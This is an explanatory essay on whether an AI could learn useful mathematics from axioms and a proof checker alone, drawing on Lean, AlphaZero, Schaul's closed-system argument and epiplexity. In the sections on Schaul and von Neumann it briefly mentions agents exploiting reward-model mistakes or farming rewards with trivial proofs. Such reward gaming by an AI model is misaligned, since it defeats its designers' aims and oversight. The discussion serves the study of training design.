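# Can a Language Model Learn Mathematics, or Any Truth-Seeking Goal, Without Contact with the Real World?

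## Formal proof, language models and degrees of contact with the world

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Mathematicians settle claims by proof rather than observation, and they can write a proof so exactly that a computer can check every step without information from outside the proof. This raises the question of whether an AI system could learn mathematics from the rules of proof alone, and whether what it learned would be useful as well as true. Here, "contact" means any route by which facts about the world, or people's choices, reach a learning system.

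AI systems already write research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with computer-checkable code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use such code. But these systems start from an enormous amount of human writing, so we can't tell from their success how much of it came from that writing and how much from the rules of proof.

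### A proof in five lines

A formal system is a precise symbolic language together with axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules of inference (which derive new statements from established ones). Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, traces the idea that such systems could hold all of mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory (1908) and the first volume of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1931 Kurt Gödel remarked that these systems captured all the methods of proof then in use. In the same paper he proved that any consistent system of this kind leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled.

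A very small formal system is enough to show how this works. Its statements consist of letters and an arrow, where A → B reads "if A, then B". It has two axiom schemes, which are patterns that yield an axiom whenever someone puts formulas in place of the letters:

- Scheme 1: F → (G → F). If F holds, it still holds when G is assumed as well.
- Scheme 2: (F → (G → H)) → ((F → G) → (F → H)). If F leads to "G implies H", and F also leads to G, then F leads to H.

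The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets us conclude Y from X and X → Y. The task is to prove A → A, "if A, then A". This is obvious to anyone who knows what "if" means, but it is not an axiom, so it needs a proof.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A → (A → A) | Scheme 1, with A for both F and G |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | Scheme 1, with A for F and A → A for G |
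| 3 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Scheme 2, with A for F, A → A for G and A for H |
| 4 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | Modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A → A | Modus ponens on lines 1 and 4 |

Line 3 has the form "line 2 implies line 4", so modus ponens gives line 4. Line 4 has the form "line 1 implies line 5", so a second use of modus ponens gives line 5. *Theorem idALT* in the Metamath Proof Explorer, a large online collection of formal proofs, gives the same five lines and notes that they appear step for step in at least four logic textbooks. The proof does not depend on what A is about. TUM's lecture slides *Hilbert Systems* point out that it works for any formula.

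Checking the proof in the table takes only pattern matching. Finding the proof is harder, because nothing about the goal A → A suggests substituting A → A for G in line 2. The Munich slides describe such systems as "easy to define, hard to use." *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses the same two schemes and adds a third for negation. The resulting system is sound, meaning it proves only valid formulas of classical propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), and complete, meaning it can prove all of them. Neither property makes proofs short or easy to find. Deciding whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case.

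Longer proofs are manageable because they can use a library of definitions and theorems already proved. Once A → A is in the library, a later proof can cite it in one line instead of repeating its five-line proof. Metamath's main proof of A → A is shorter than the one above because it uses theorems proved earlier in the collection.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. The most important one here is the core of Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code.

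Lean writes proofs as expressions in type theory rather than as numbered lines. Every expression has a type that fixes what kind of thing it is, much as a programming language separates numbers from text. The textbook for Lean explains that a statement counts as a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of A → B is then a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B, and modus ponens is applying that function. The proof of A → A is the function that returns its input, which Lean users write as `fun h => h`. This proof is much shorter than the table because type theory has a rule for temporarily assuming A, which the system used in the table lacks. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression's type is the statement being proved.

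People rarely write these expressions out in full. They use tactics, small programs that build the expressions for them, and AI systems can do the same. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks the finished expressions. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic may therefore fail to produce a proof, but it cannot make a false theorem pass.

The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) reports fixing the flaw within an hour of the bug report. Lean now ships with four additional kernels. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), one of them comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent,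 though that proof assumes set theory is consistent. For most purposes, then, the risk of accepting an invalid proof is small, and it is smaller still when several independent kernels accept the same proof.

Two other gaps matter more for the question of contact, because better software does not close them. One is that the checker takes its axioms as given. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual lists three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on, and users may add more. Adding a false axiom can make false statements provable, and Lean cannot check that new axioms are consistent.

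The other gap lies between a formal statement and what people mean by it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this misstatement as well-formed. It would reject any attempted proof of it, but it would accept a proof of a different misstatement that happened to be true. A competent reader spots the zero quickly, but other statements are harder to check. In one recent AI-written formalization, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. Checking a formal statement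 against its intended meaning requires some access to that meaning, which the rules of the formal system do not supply.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called weights. Before training, software sets the weights at random, so the network's output is noise. The training text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole text. Pachocki (2026),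 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that this process produces. The penalty measures only agreement with the text. Training still improves a model's arithmetic, because people mostly write correct sums and knowing how to add helps to predict them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward may come from people, from a second model that imitates their judgments, or from a program that checks the answer, such as a proof checker that returns 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. Researchers call this last kind a verifiable reward. Because this training doesn't have the model imitate text, the model can settle on methods that nobody has written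 down. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from text, but it can also start from random weights.

### Five degrees of contact

"Without contact with the real world" could describe several quite different setups. It helps to order them by what reaches the system.

1. Axioms and rules only. The model starts with random weights. It receives a formal system and a checker, and no problems, proofs or text.
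2. Human-chosen problem statements. People supply a list of statements to prove, but no proofs.
3. Mathematical text and formal libraries. The system learns from textbooks, papers or a library such as mathlib.
4. General human text. The training data also covers physics, engineering, history, shopping lists and everything else people write about.
5. Measurement and experiment. The system receives readings from instruments, or can act on the world and observe what happens.

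Ota and colleagues designed their study for the first degree of contact. Their agent has no theorem library, no collection of proofs, no prior training on language and no list of practice problems. The researchers use human-written problems only to test it afterwards. The agent builds proofs on a stack, a pile of formulas where it can reach only the top. It has four moves: put one of the three axiom schemes on the stack, or apply modus ponens to the top two formulas. The proof of A → A takes five moves (scheme 1, scheme 1, scheme 2, modus ponens, modus ponens), in the same order as the lines of the table. The agent doesn't have to guess the awkward substitution in line 2, because a standard matching procedure works out what the letters must be for modus ponens to apply.

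Moving to the second degree is a bigger step than it looks. Even without proofs, a list of problems carries information, since somebody chose those statements from an endless supply because they seemed worth proving. Libraries carry much more. Avigad describes how much experimentation goes into a good formal definition. For instance, mathematicians use many kinds of limit, and formalizing each one separately produces a huge number of near-identical theorems, which a more abstract notion called a filter avoids. A model that learns from the library gets the filter ready-made, along with the judgment behind it.

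General text adds second-hand facts about the world, including the results of experiments and the reasons people wanted certain mathematics. At the fifth degree, by contrast, the system can obtain an answer that nobody has yet written down. The degrees usually accumulate, so a model with general text also has mathematical text, but they don't have to. For example, a robot could learn from its sensors without processing a sentence.

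Even the first degree depends on people, who chose the axioms, the logic and the learning algorithm. Ota and colleagues also wrote the criteria by which their agent decides which theorems to keep: it prefers general statements to special cases, and among those it favours the ones it has trouble proving again. The axioms of larger systems also have a history. Russell found in 1901 that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction, and as Hales recounts, both Zermelo's axioms and Russell's type theory were responses to that crisis. An agent that starts from either one relies on a repair that people made to mathematics they already had. Such an agent may still be a closed system, meaning that it receives nothing from outside once it has started.

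### Three senses of "useful"

A proof checker can certify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but most such theorems are useless. People who argue over whether a machine could find the useful ones are often talking about different things.

One sense is internal usefulness, meaning how much a theorem shortens or enables other proofs in the same formal system. A program can measure this without outside help, for example by counting how many later proofs cite the theorem or how many steps it saves. Even A → A, which is too trivial to publish as a discovery, does well by this standard.

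Mathematicians usually want more than that. Avigad describes their subject as finding abstractions that let people think more efficiently, communicate precisely, solve hard problems and agree on what has been justified. He quotes Peter Scholze, who had asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem of his own. Scholze said the project gave him not only confirmation but also an understanding of why the proof worked, which he had lacked before. This kind of value depends on the reader, and a theorem can have it without being cited often.

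The third sense is usefulness for describing or changing the physical world. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack equal spheres, emphasizes this sense when he says that what matters to him is the reliability of mathematics "in support of science and civilization."

Some theorems are useful in all three senses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a bound on the inner product of two vectors, is often cited in formal proofs, mathematicians value it because it applies widely, and physicists derive Heisenberg's uncertainty principle from it. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, is famous almost entirely because mathematicians find it interesting. The answer to the question in the title therefore depends on which degree of contact and which sense of "useful" one means. If a program with random weights found lemmas that sped up its own proofs, that would be good evidence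 that internal usefulness needs only axioms and a checker, but much weaker evidence that the program could arrive at the mathematics a physicist needs.

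## The view that axioms and a proof checker are enough

Some researchers think the first degree of contact could be enough. On this view, a system with axioms, a proof checker and a lot of computation could develop mathematics without reading anything people have written. The main reason for optimism comes from board games.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with the rules of each game and no human games to study. Its neural network started with random weights, so at first it played at random.

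The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each legal move, along with a guess v at the final result. A search procedure then explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions and moves it has rarely tried. The search returns its own, usually better, move probabilities π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then fix the result z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

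(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's predicted result towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps its weights small. The search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so training the network to match it gives the next search better predictions to start from, and that search finds even better moves.

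Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program built on human chess knowledge. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero's openings are more relevant to mathematics than its playing strength. During training, it independently found and often played each of the 12 openings most common in a large database of human games. So at least some of what looks like accumulated human culture in chess follows from the rules, and a learner with enough computation can recover it. Supporters of the axioms-only view would expect a learner to discover prime numbers or groups in the same way.

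DeepMind used one algorithm, AlphaZero, for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero shows that a learner can master one formal system from its rules, but it gives no reason to expect the skill to carry over to another.

### Mathematics as a game

McAllester (2020), in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, asked whether a similar system could learn mathematics, and called the hypothetical system MathZero. He noted that it would first need a definition of the game: "What are the rules and what is the objective?" The rules are easier to define, since a formal system supplies them. For the objective he proposed classification, which means listing all the instances of a concept, counting isomorphic instances as the same. Two structures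 are isomorphic when a one-to-one relabelling of their elements turns one into the other.

Finite sets are the simplest example. A relabelling between two finite sets exists exactly when they have the same number of elements, so classifying finite sets yields one class for each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The natural numbers thus arise from a question posed without reference to numbers. If each element also carries a label from a fixed collection, the classification yields multisets, which record how often each label occurs.

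This objective is appealing because much of mathematics consists of classifying things, and it is precise enough to state formally. But McAllester's paper develops the underlying type theory and its rules for isomorphism, not a system that plays the game. The player also still has to choose which concept to classify, since his formal language can define groups but also endlessly many other kinds of structure that no mathematician has ever wanted to classify.

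In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built an agent that starts from axioms and random weights. They describe mathematics as "a game of conjecture and proof", and their agent both proposes statements and tries to prove them. They argue that if AlphaZero's method worked for mathematics, AI would no longer depend on human examples. It could explore new areas of mathematics as readily as known ones, because it could generate unlimited training data from axioms.

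Poesia and colleagues also identify a "crucial and often neglected difference" between mathematics and board games. Chess has a fixed starting position, and its rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a checker can determine whether a proof is correct, but the rules don't determine which statement to try to prove. Mathematicians choose their own goals, and Poesia and colleagues count deciding which conjectures are worth considering as one of their key skills.

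Instead of pursuing a fixed goal, the agent aims for conjectures that it can only just prove, and these get harder as it improves. As in self-play, where the opponent is always about as strong as the player, this keeps the agent supplied with suitable exercises. But it doesn't lead the agent to good theorems, because a long, arbitrary formula can be as hard to prove as an important result.

### Schaul's argument about closed systems

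Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most general argument for learning without outside contact in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He claims that an agent trained within a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is good enough, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough resources.

Schaul's claim depends on distinguishing a closed system, an agent inside it and an observer outside it. The system has no inputs or outputs, but the agent has both, and it changes as it learns. The observer measures the agent's performance and so determines what counts as getting better. Because the system is closed, the observer's judgments can't reach the agent. The agent has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function that somebody wrote before the system was sealed. Schaul calls the process self-improvement if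 the agent's own outputs influence what it later learns from and its measured performance keeps rising.

Schaul's condition on feedback is that the proxy must agree with the observer's measure, even as the agent changes, and carry enough information to learn from. His condition on coverage is that the agent must keep exploring every region the observer cares about. Because it generates its own training data, it may otherwise settle into a narrow routine. The last condition is enough memory and computation, which Schaul mostly sets aside on the grounds that computing power keeps growing.

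The phrase "any desired capability" therefore covers less than it may seem to. The observer's wishes have to be built into the proxy from the start, so the argument is about what a system can do after people have, in effect, told it what they want.

Schaul illustrates the argument with mathematics. His observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The closed system contains an agent that reads and writes formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems or conjectures, and an initially empty list L of lemmas. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in C. It can also formulate its own statements and add them to L. Over time it may learn to break theorems into parts, build reusable lemmas and prove more of C, until its verified knowledge includes the Riemann hypothesis.

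In mathematics, a proof checker meets part of the feedback condition because it applies the same rules however good the agent becomes. A reward model trained on human preferences can drift away from what people want, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Schaul acknowledges in a footnote that relying on a proof checker "sidesteps most of the challenge of feedback", and that mathematics is therefore not fully representative of the process he has in mind.

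The rest of the feedback condition is harder to meet. The agent is rewarded for proving statements in C, so someone has to choose those statements. If mathematicians fill C with problems about prime numbers, the system has the second degree of contact, not the first. If the agent could fill C itself, it could collect rewards forever by adding and proving 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on. Schaul's design prevents this by putting the agent's own statements in L, where proofs earn no reward. A lemma earns a reward only if it helps to prove something in C, so the agent's judgment of which lemmas are useful depends on a list it did not write.

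The reward must also be informative. The checker outputs only yes or no, so each verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits. AlphaZero mostly avoids this problem because its opponent improves along with it, which keeps the games close. An agent that attempted the Riemann hypothesis directly would learn very little from the checker's rejections. It needs a graded series of easier problems, which again have to come from C or from its own conjectures.

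A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach every theorem, but the number of possible proofs grows too quickly for this to be practical. The agent of Ota and colleagues has only four possible moves. With five moves, it can produce 54 sequences that could leave a single formula on the stack, including the proof of A → A. With 51 moves, it can produce about 10²⁵. A computer that tried a billion of these a second would need nearly 400 million years to try them all, and a 51-move proof is still far shorter than most proofs in research mathematics.

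So in mathematics the agent has to know where to look for proofs. As Schaul notes, good feedback doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find the behaviour it rewards. The checker would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but only once a person or program had written one.

Schaul suggests training on many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and scoring function, and having a higher-level critic choose which games are worth playing. The agent could eventually invent new games, but Schaul leaves open whether the critic could rely on measures such as the agent's rate of learning to judge which games are good. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that help to improve themselves, reports a similar difficulty. It describes an attempt to define "interestingness" as the promise of future progress in compressing data, and to treat it as a bottleneck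 for such systems.

Schaul's argument works well for an observer who wants proofs of the statements on a given list, because the checker settles correctness and the remaining problem is a very hard search. The argument shows much less for an observer who wants useful mathematics, because the system would need a proxy for usefulness and the checker doesn't provide one.

### The objection from information theory

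Everything an axioms-only agent produces comes from running a program on a short list of axioms. Another objection is that running a program on fixed data can't add information, so the agent can't learn anything that wasn't there at the start. If this were sound, it would rule out the whole project. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set out several mathematical results that seem to support the objection, then reply to it.

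Shannon entropy, the oldest measure of information, is the average of log₂(1/P(x)) over the possible values x of a random quantity X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. For any deterministic function f, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), where H is entropy, so deterministic computation can't increase entropy. The axioms of a formal system are fixed, so they have zero entropy, and so does every theorem that a deterministic program derives from them.

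Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any, even if the processing includes random steps. Suppose a source W produces data X, and a program turns X into an output Y. The data processing inequality states that I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing the other.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in single objects rather than random quantities. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any computable function f, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. A program that mechanically lists the first million theorems needs the axioms, the listing procedure and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. By this measure, those million theorems contain hardly more information than the axioms.

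Singling out one theorem from that list of a million, however, can take up to 20 further bits. These bits record a choice, because the axioms determine the whole list but not which theorem someone should care about.

The objection also applies in practice when language models are trained on their own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies R-Zero, a method in which one part of a system invents questions and another answers them. R-Zero has no independent way to check the answers, so it samples several for each question and treats the most common one as correct. Wang and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds on a small language model, using a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on problems held back for testing peaked in round 4 and was declining from round 9.

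*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a self-training loop as "information-closed" if nothing independent of the model's current state enters it. Fresh human data or a fixed verifier would open the loop. A proof checker is a fixed verifier, even inside what Schaul calls a closed system, because its verdicts don't change as the model changes. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that models can improve themselves just by reproducing their own output, but they agree that in formal domains, axioms and proof checkers can supply the independent standard that such a loop lacks.

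This protects an axioms-only agent from one known failure, but it doesn't answer the objection. A proof checker is a fairly short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the agent, the axioms and the checker together still contain very little information, however long they run.

### The reply from limited computation

AlphaZero's success suggests that the objection is flawed. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By classical measures of information, the network has learned almost nothing, even though AlphaZero went from playing random moves to beating Stockfish.

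Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, chess contains very little information, because a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. That search takes far too long for an observer with limited time, who needs something else, such as knowledge of which positions tend to be good.

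They therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Imagine compressing a dataset X in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and the second is whatever is needed to pin down the actual data once P is known. Only programs that run within the time limit are allowed. Let P* be the program that minimises the total length,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

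where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is an average over X. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of X. The remaining part, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a short one that treats all strings as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low on both, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. Data with high epiplexity lie between these cases, where a longer program improves prediction enough to justify its extra length.

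Under these definitions, computation can create information. The clearest proof concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. The output has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. Cryptographers widely believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. However, this result shows only that computation can create new randomness, and a learner needs new structure.

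Finzi and colleagues' evidence about structure comes mainly from experiments. One experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight patterns that three cells can hold, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. They used models of many sizes, from 1 to 9 layers, and estimated both kinds of information for a test set of 100 million tokens.

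They compared three rules that are equally short and cost the same to run:

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The network quickly learned to predict the row | Low | Low |
| 30 | The network made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The network kept improving slowly as computation increased | Medium | High |

Under rule 15 the row follows a simple repeating pattern, and under rule 30 it becomes too scrambled for the networks to predict. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, so a network can predict the row better by learning about them. None of this structure appears explicitly in the rule, which is a table of eight entries.

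In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers had networks predict 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and they acquired more structure as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the more compact description, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. This suggests that the learned structure substituted for computation that the smaller networks couldn't do.

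A prover with unlimited time would need only the axioms, but one with limited time benefits from keeping a library of lemmas. On this view, mathematical knowledge consists largely of shortcuts through computations that would otherwise be too long, and a system can discover these shortcuts without outside input.

*Financial Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper that applies the idea to markets, notes that if a learner receives the code that generates its data, the structure left for it to learn can collapse. This could be a problem for an axioms-only prover, which has that code in the form of the axioms and the rules of inference. But the collapse should happen only when the learner has enough compute to run the code until it gets its answers, as in the experiment with rule 54. In formal proof it usually doesn't, because even propositional logic has no known method that is fast in every case.

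The classical inequalities are still true. Zenil and colleagues describe them as a ceiling on the available information, and argue that computation changes which parts of that information a limited learner can reach. If W is the mass of the electron, a program's output can't contain more information about W than the axioms of set theory do, which is practically none, however long the program runs. The objection holds in full for facts like this one, but fails for theorems, because the axioms already determine what follows from them, and the learner is short of time rather than data.

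### Structure that may be irrelevant

The reply has gaps even if its premises are accepted. Finzi and colleagues prove only that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they call a very modest amount of structure. For larger amounts, they rely on estimates from trained networks. They made these estimates for cellular automata, recorded chess games, text, images and video, but not for formal proofs.

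The larger gap is that epiplexity measures how many bits of structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues say that it may or may not help with any particular task. In one test, they trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first led to higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

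Models can sometimes use structure learned from artificial data on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited by Finzi and colleagues, found that models trained on cellular automata in the same broad class as rule 54 did better on later tasks than models trained on other automata. This gives the axioms-only view some support, since nobody designed those automata with the later tasks in mind. But people chose the tasks and compared the results, so the experiment doesn't show that a system could have picked the right automata by itself.

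The blogger lydianottingham, who writes as an outsider to the field, makes a related point about earlier attempts to get around the data processing inequality. She argues that information can enter through the choice of which computation to run. For example, someone with enough computing power could decrypt a message with every possible key, but they would need to know something about the language it was written in to recognise the real message among the gibberish.

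A program that lists every theorem that follows from the axioms will include all the useful ones, but a proof checker can't pick them out, because it confirms the useless ones too. Training a network on this list wouldn't solve the problem. If the statements were arbitrary, the network would learn shortcuts for proving arbitrary statements, and these might have little in common with the mathematics that people want.

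## The view that useful mathematics depends on people and the physical world

Several leading mathematicians have argued that people can tell useful theorems from useless ones because they have things a closed system lacks, such as experience of the physical world and colleagues who want to understand the result. If so, a closed system would mostly produce true theorems that nobody has a use for.

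### How quickly theorems multiply

Useful theorems are a tiny share of all theorems. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, picture a formal system as a network with the axioms at the bottom. Each inference step links the statements it uses to the statement it produces. A statement's depth is the fewest layers of inference needed to reach it. The number of provable statements grows at least doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

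They illustrate this with what they call "the silliest example", which uses only the rule that two proved statements can be joined with "and" (written ∧). If the first layer has k statements and each new layer contains every pair from the layer before, the layers have k, k², k⁴, k⁸ and so on, with k^(2^j) statements after j steps.

With two starting statements, A and B, the first new layer contains A ∧ A, A ∧ B, B ∧ A and B ∧ B. After that, each layer has the square of the previous number:

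| Layer | Statements in the layer | Letters in each statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 |

Layer 5 has more than four billion statements, and layer 9 has more statements than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet the 65,536 statements in layer 4 express only three facts. One statement contains only A's and is equivalent to A, one contains only B's and is equivalent to B, and the other 65,534 are all equivalent to "A and B".

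The growth is double exponential partly because we measure it by depth. The statements also double in length with each layer, so if we count them by length, the growth in this example is only exponential. That is still far too fast for anyone to read through the results.

A library of lemmas makes proofs shorter, but Barkeshli and colleagues point out that each new lemma or definition also adds to the moves available at every later step, so the network grows even faster with depth. A prover with a badly chosen library could do worse than one with no library, and choosing well requires some idea of what is worth keeping.

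The counting argument rules out finding useful mathematics by listing theorems or picking them at random, but it doesn't show that the selection has to come from outside the system. Chess also has far more possible games than anyone could play, and AlphaZero still found the openings that people favour, because the rules determine who wins. Barkeshli and colleagues are themselves optimistic that AI will soon discover new mathematics. They ask whether some property of the network alone could distinguish the "small ribbon" of mathematics that people have explored. A later section covers attempts to measure such properties.

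But they don't assume that such a property would determine everything. They compare mathematics to evolution, where natural selection is a powerful constraint but many features of living things still depended on chance. If mathematics is similar, a closed system with good judgment could find a different ribbon from ours that might be of little use to us. Much therefore depends on how people select mathematics.

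### Von Neumann on mathematics far from its source

In *The Mathematician* (1947), John von Neumann, who worked on both pure mathematics and quantum theory, thought that mathematicians choose what to work on mostly by taste, and that taste becomes unreliable when a subject loses touch with experience. He compared mathematics with theoretical physics, where problems mostly come from outside. For example, an experiment by Albert Michelson conflicted with existing theory, and the effort to resolve the conflict led to special relativity. Mathematicians are usually free to leave a difficult problem for another, and he argued that their standards are mainly aesthetic. They want a theory to cover many apparently unrelated cases simply, and a long proof to rest on a simple principle that explains its complications.

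Von Neumann believed that mathematical ideas originate in experience, though sometimes by a long and obscure route, and that a subject then develops independently of it. He thought this was dangerous because a subject far from its source tends to develop "along the line of least resistance" and split into many insignificant branches. A subject may avoid this if neighbouring subjects have closer ties to experience, or if the people working on it have exceptionally good taste. Once a subject had degenerated, he thought the only remedy was to bring in ideas from experience again.

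A system with only axioms and a checker would be an extreme case of mathematics separated from the physical world. It would have no neighbouring subjects to draw on, and any mathematical taste it had would come from its designers or its training. If it were rewarded for every new theorem, the easiest way to earn rewards would be to prove endless trivial sums.

Von Neumann's warning is more an expert's judgment than a demonstrated result. He gave no examples of degeneration, saying they would be easy to give but too technical for his essay. Supporters of the axioms-only view could also use his account to argue that if a mature subject is guided by standards such as covering many cases with one principle, a program might be able to apply some of them without contact with the world. His argument then depends on the claim that such standards drift when nothing outside the subject corrects them.

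He also described a dispute about the rules of mathematics. In the early twentieth century, L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl objected to proving that something exists without showing how to construct it. Brouwer developed a stricter system, intuitionism, which von Neumann estimated would have disrupted about half of modern mathematics. David Hilbert hoped to show, by methods Brouwer would accept, that the ordinary rules could never lead to a contradiction, but Gödel's work convinced von Neumann that this was essentially hopeless.

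Most mathematicians kept the ordinary rules anyway. According to von Neumann, they did so because the rules gave elegant and useful results and stood on at least as sound a foundation as the existence of the electron. He admitted that his own views on absolute mathematical truth had changed three times during the dispute. A proof checker can enforce either set of rules, so an agent that starts from the ordinary ones benefits from a choice people made partly because those rules had served science well.

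### Thurston on understanding shared among people

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, put more weight on people than on the physical world. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he criticised a popular picture in which mathematicians start with axioms and a supply of important questions, then look for proofs. He noted that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from.

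Thurston also thought it misrepresented what people want from the answers. Someone new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that the list wasn't what they wanted. His more serious example was Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, by a massive computation, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it.

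Thurston wrote that people understand a concept in many ways, and that without great care the differences start to disappear once someone translates the ideas into formal definitions. His example was the derivative, which measures how fast a function is changing. It is the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what you see when you look at a graph through more and more powerful microscopes. It is also a set of rules for manipulating symbols and a precise statement about limits. Thurston remembered learning each of these as something new and then having to reconcile it with the others.

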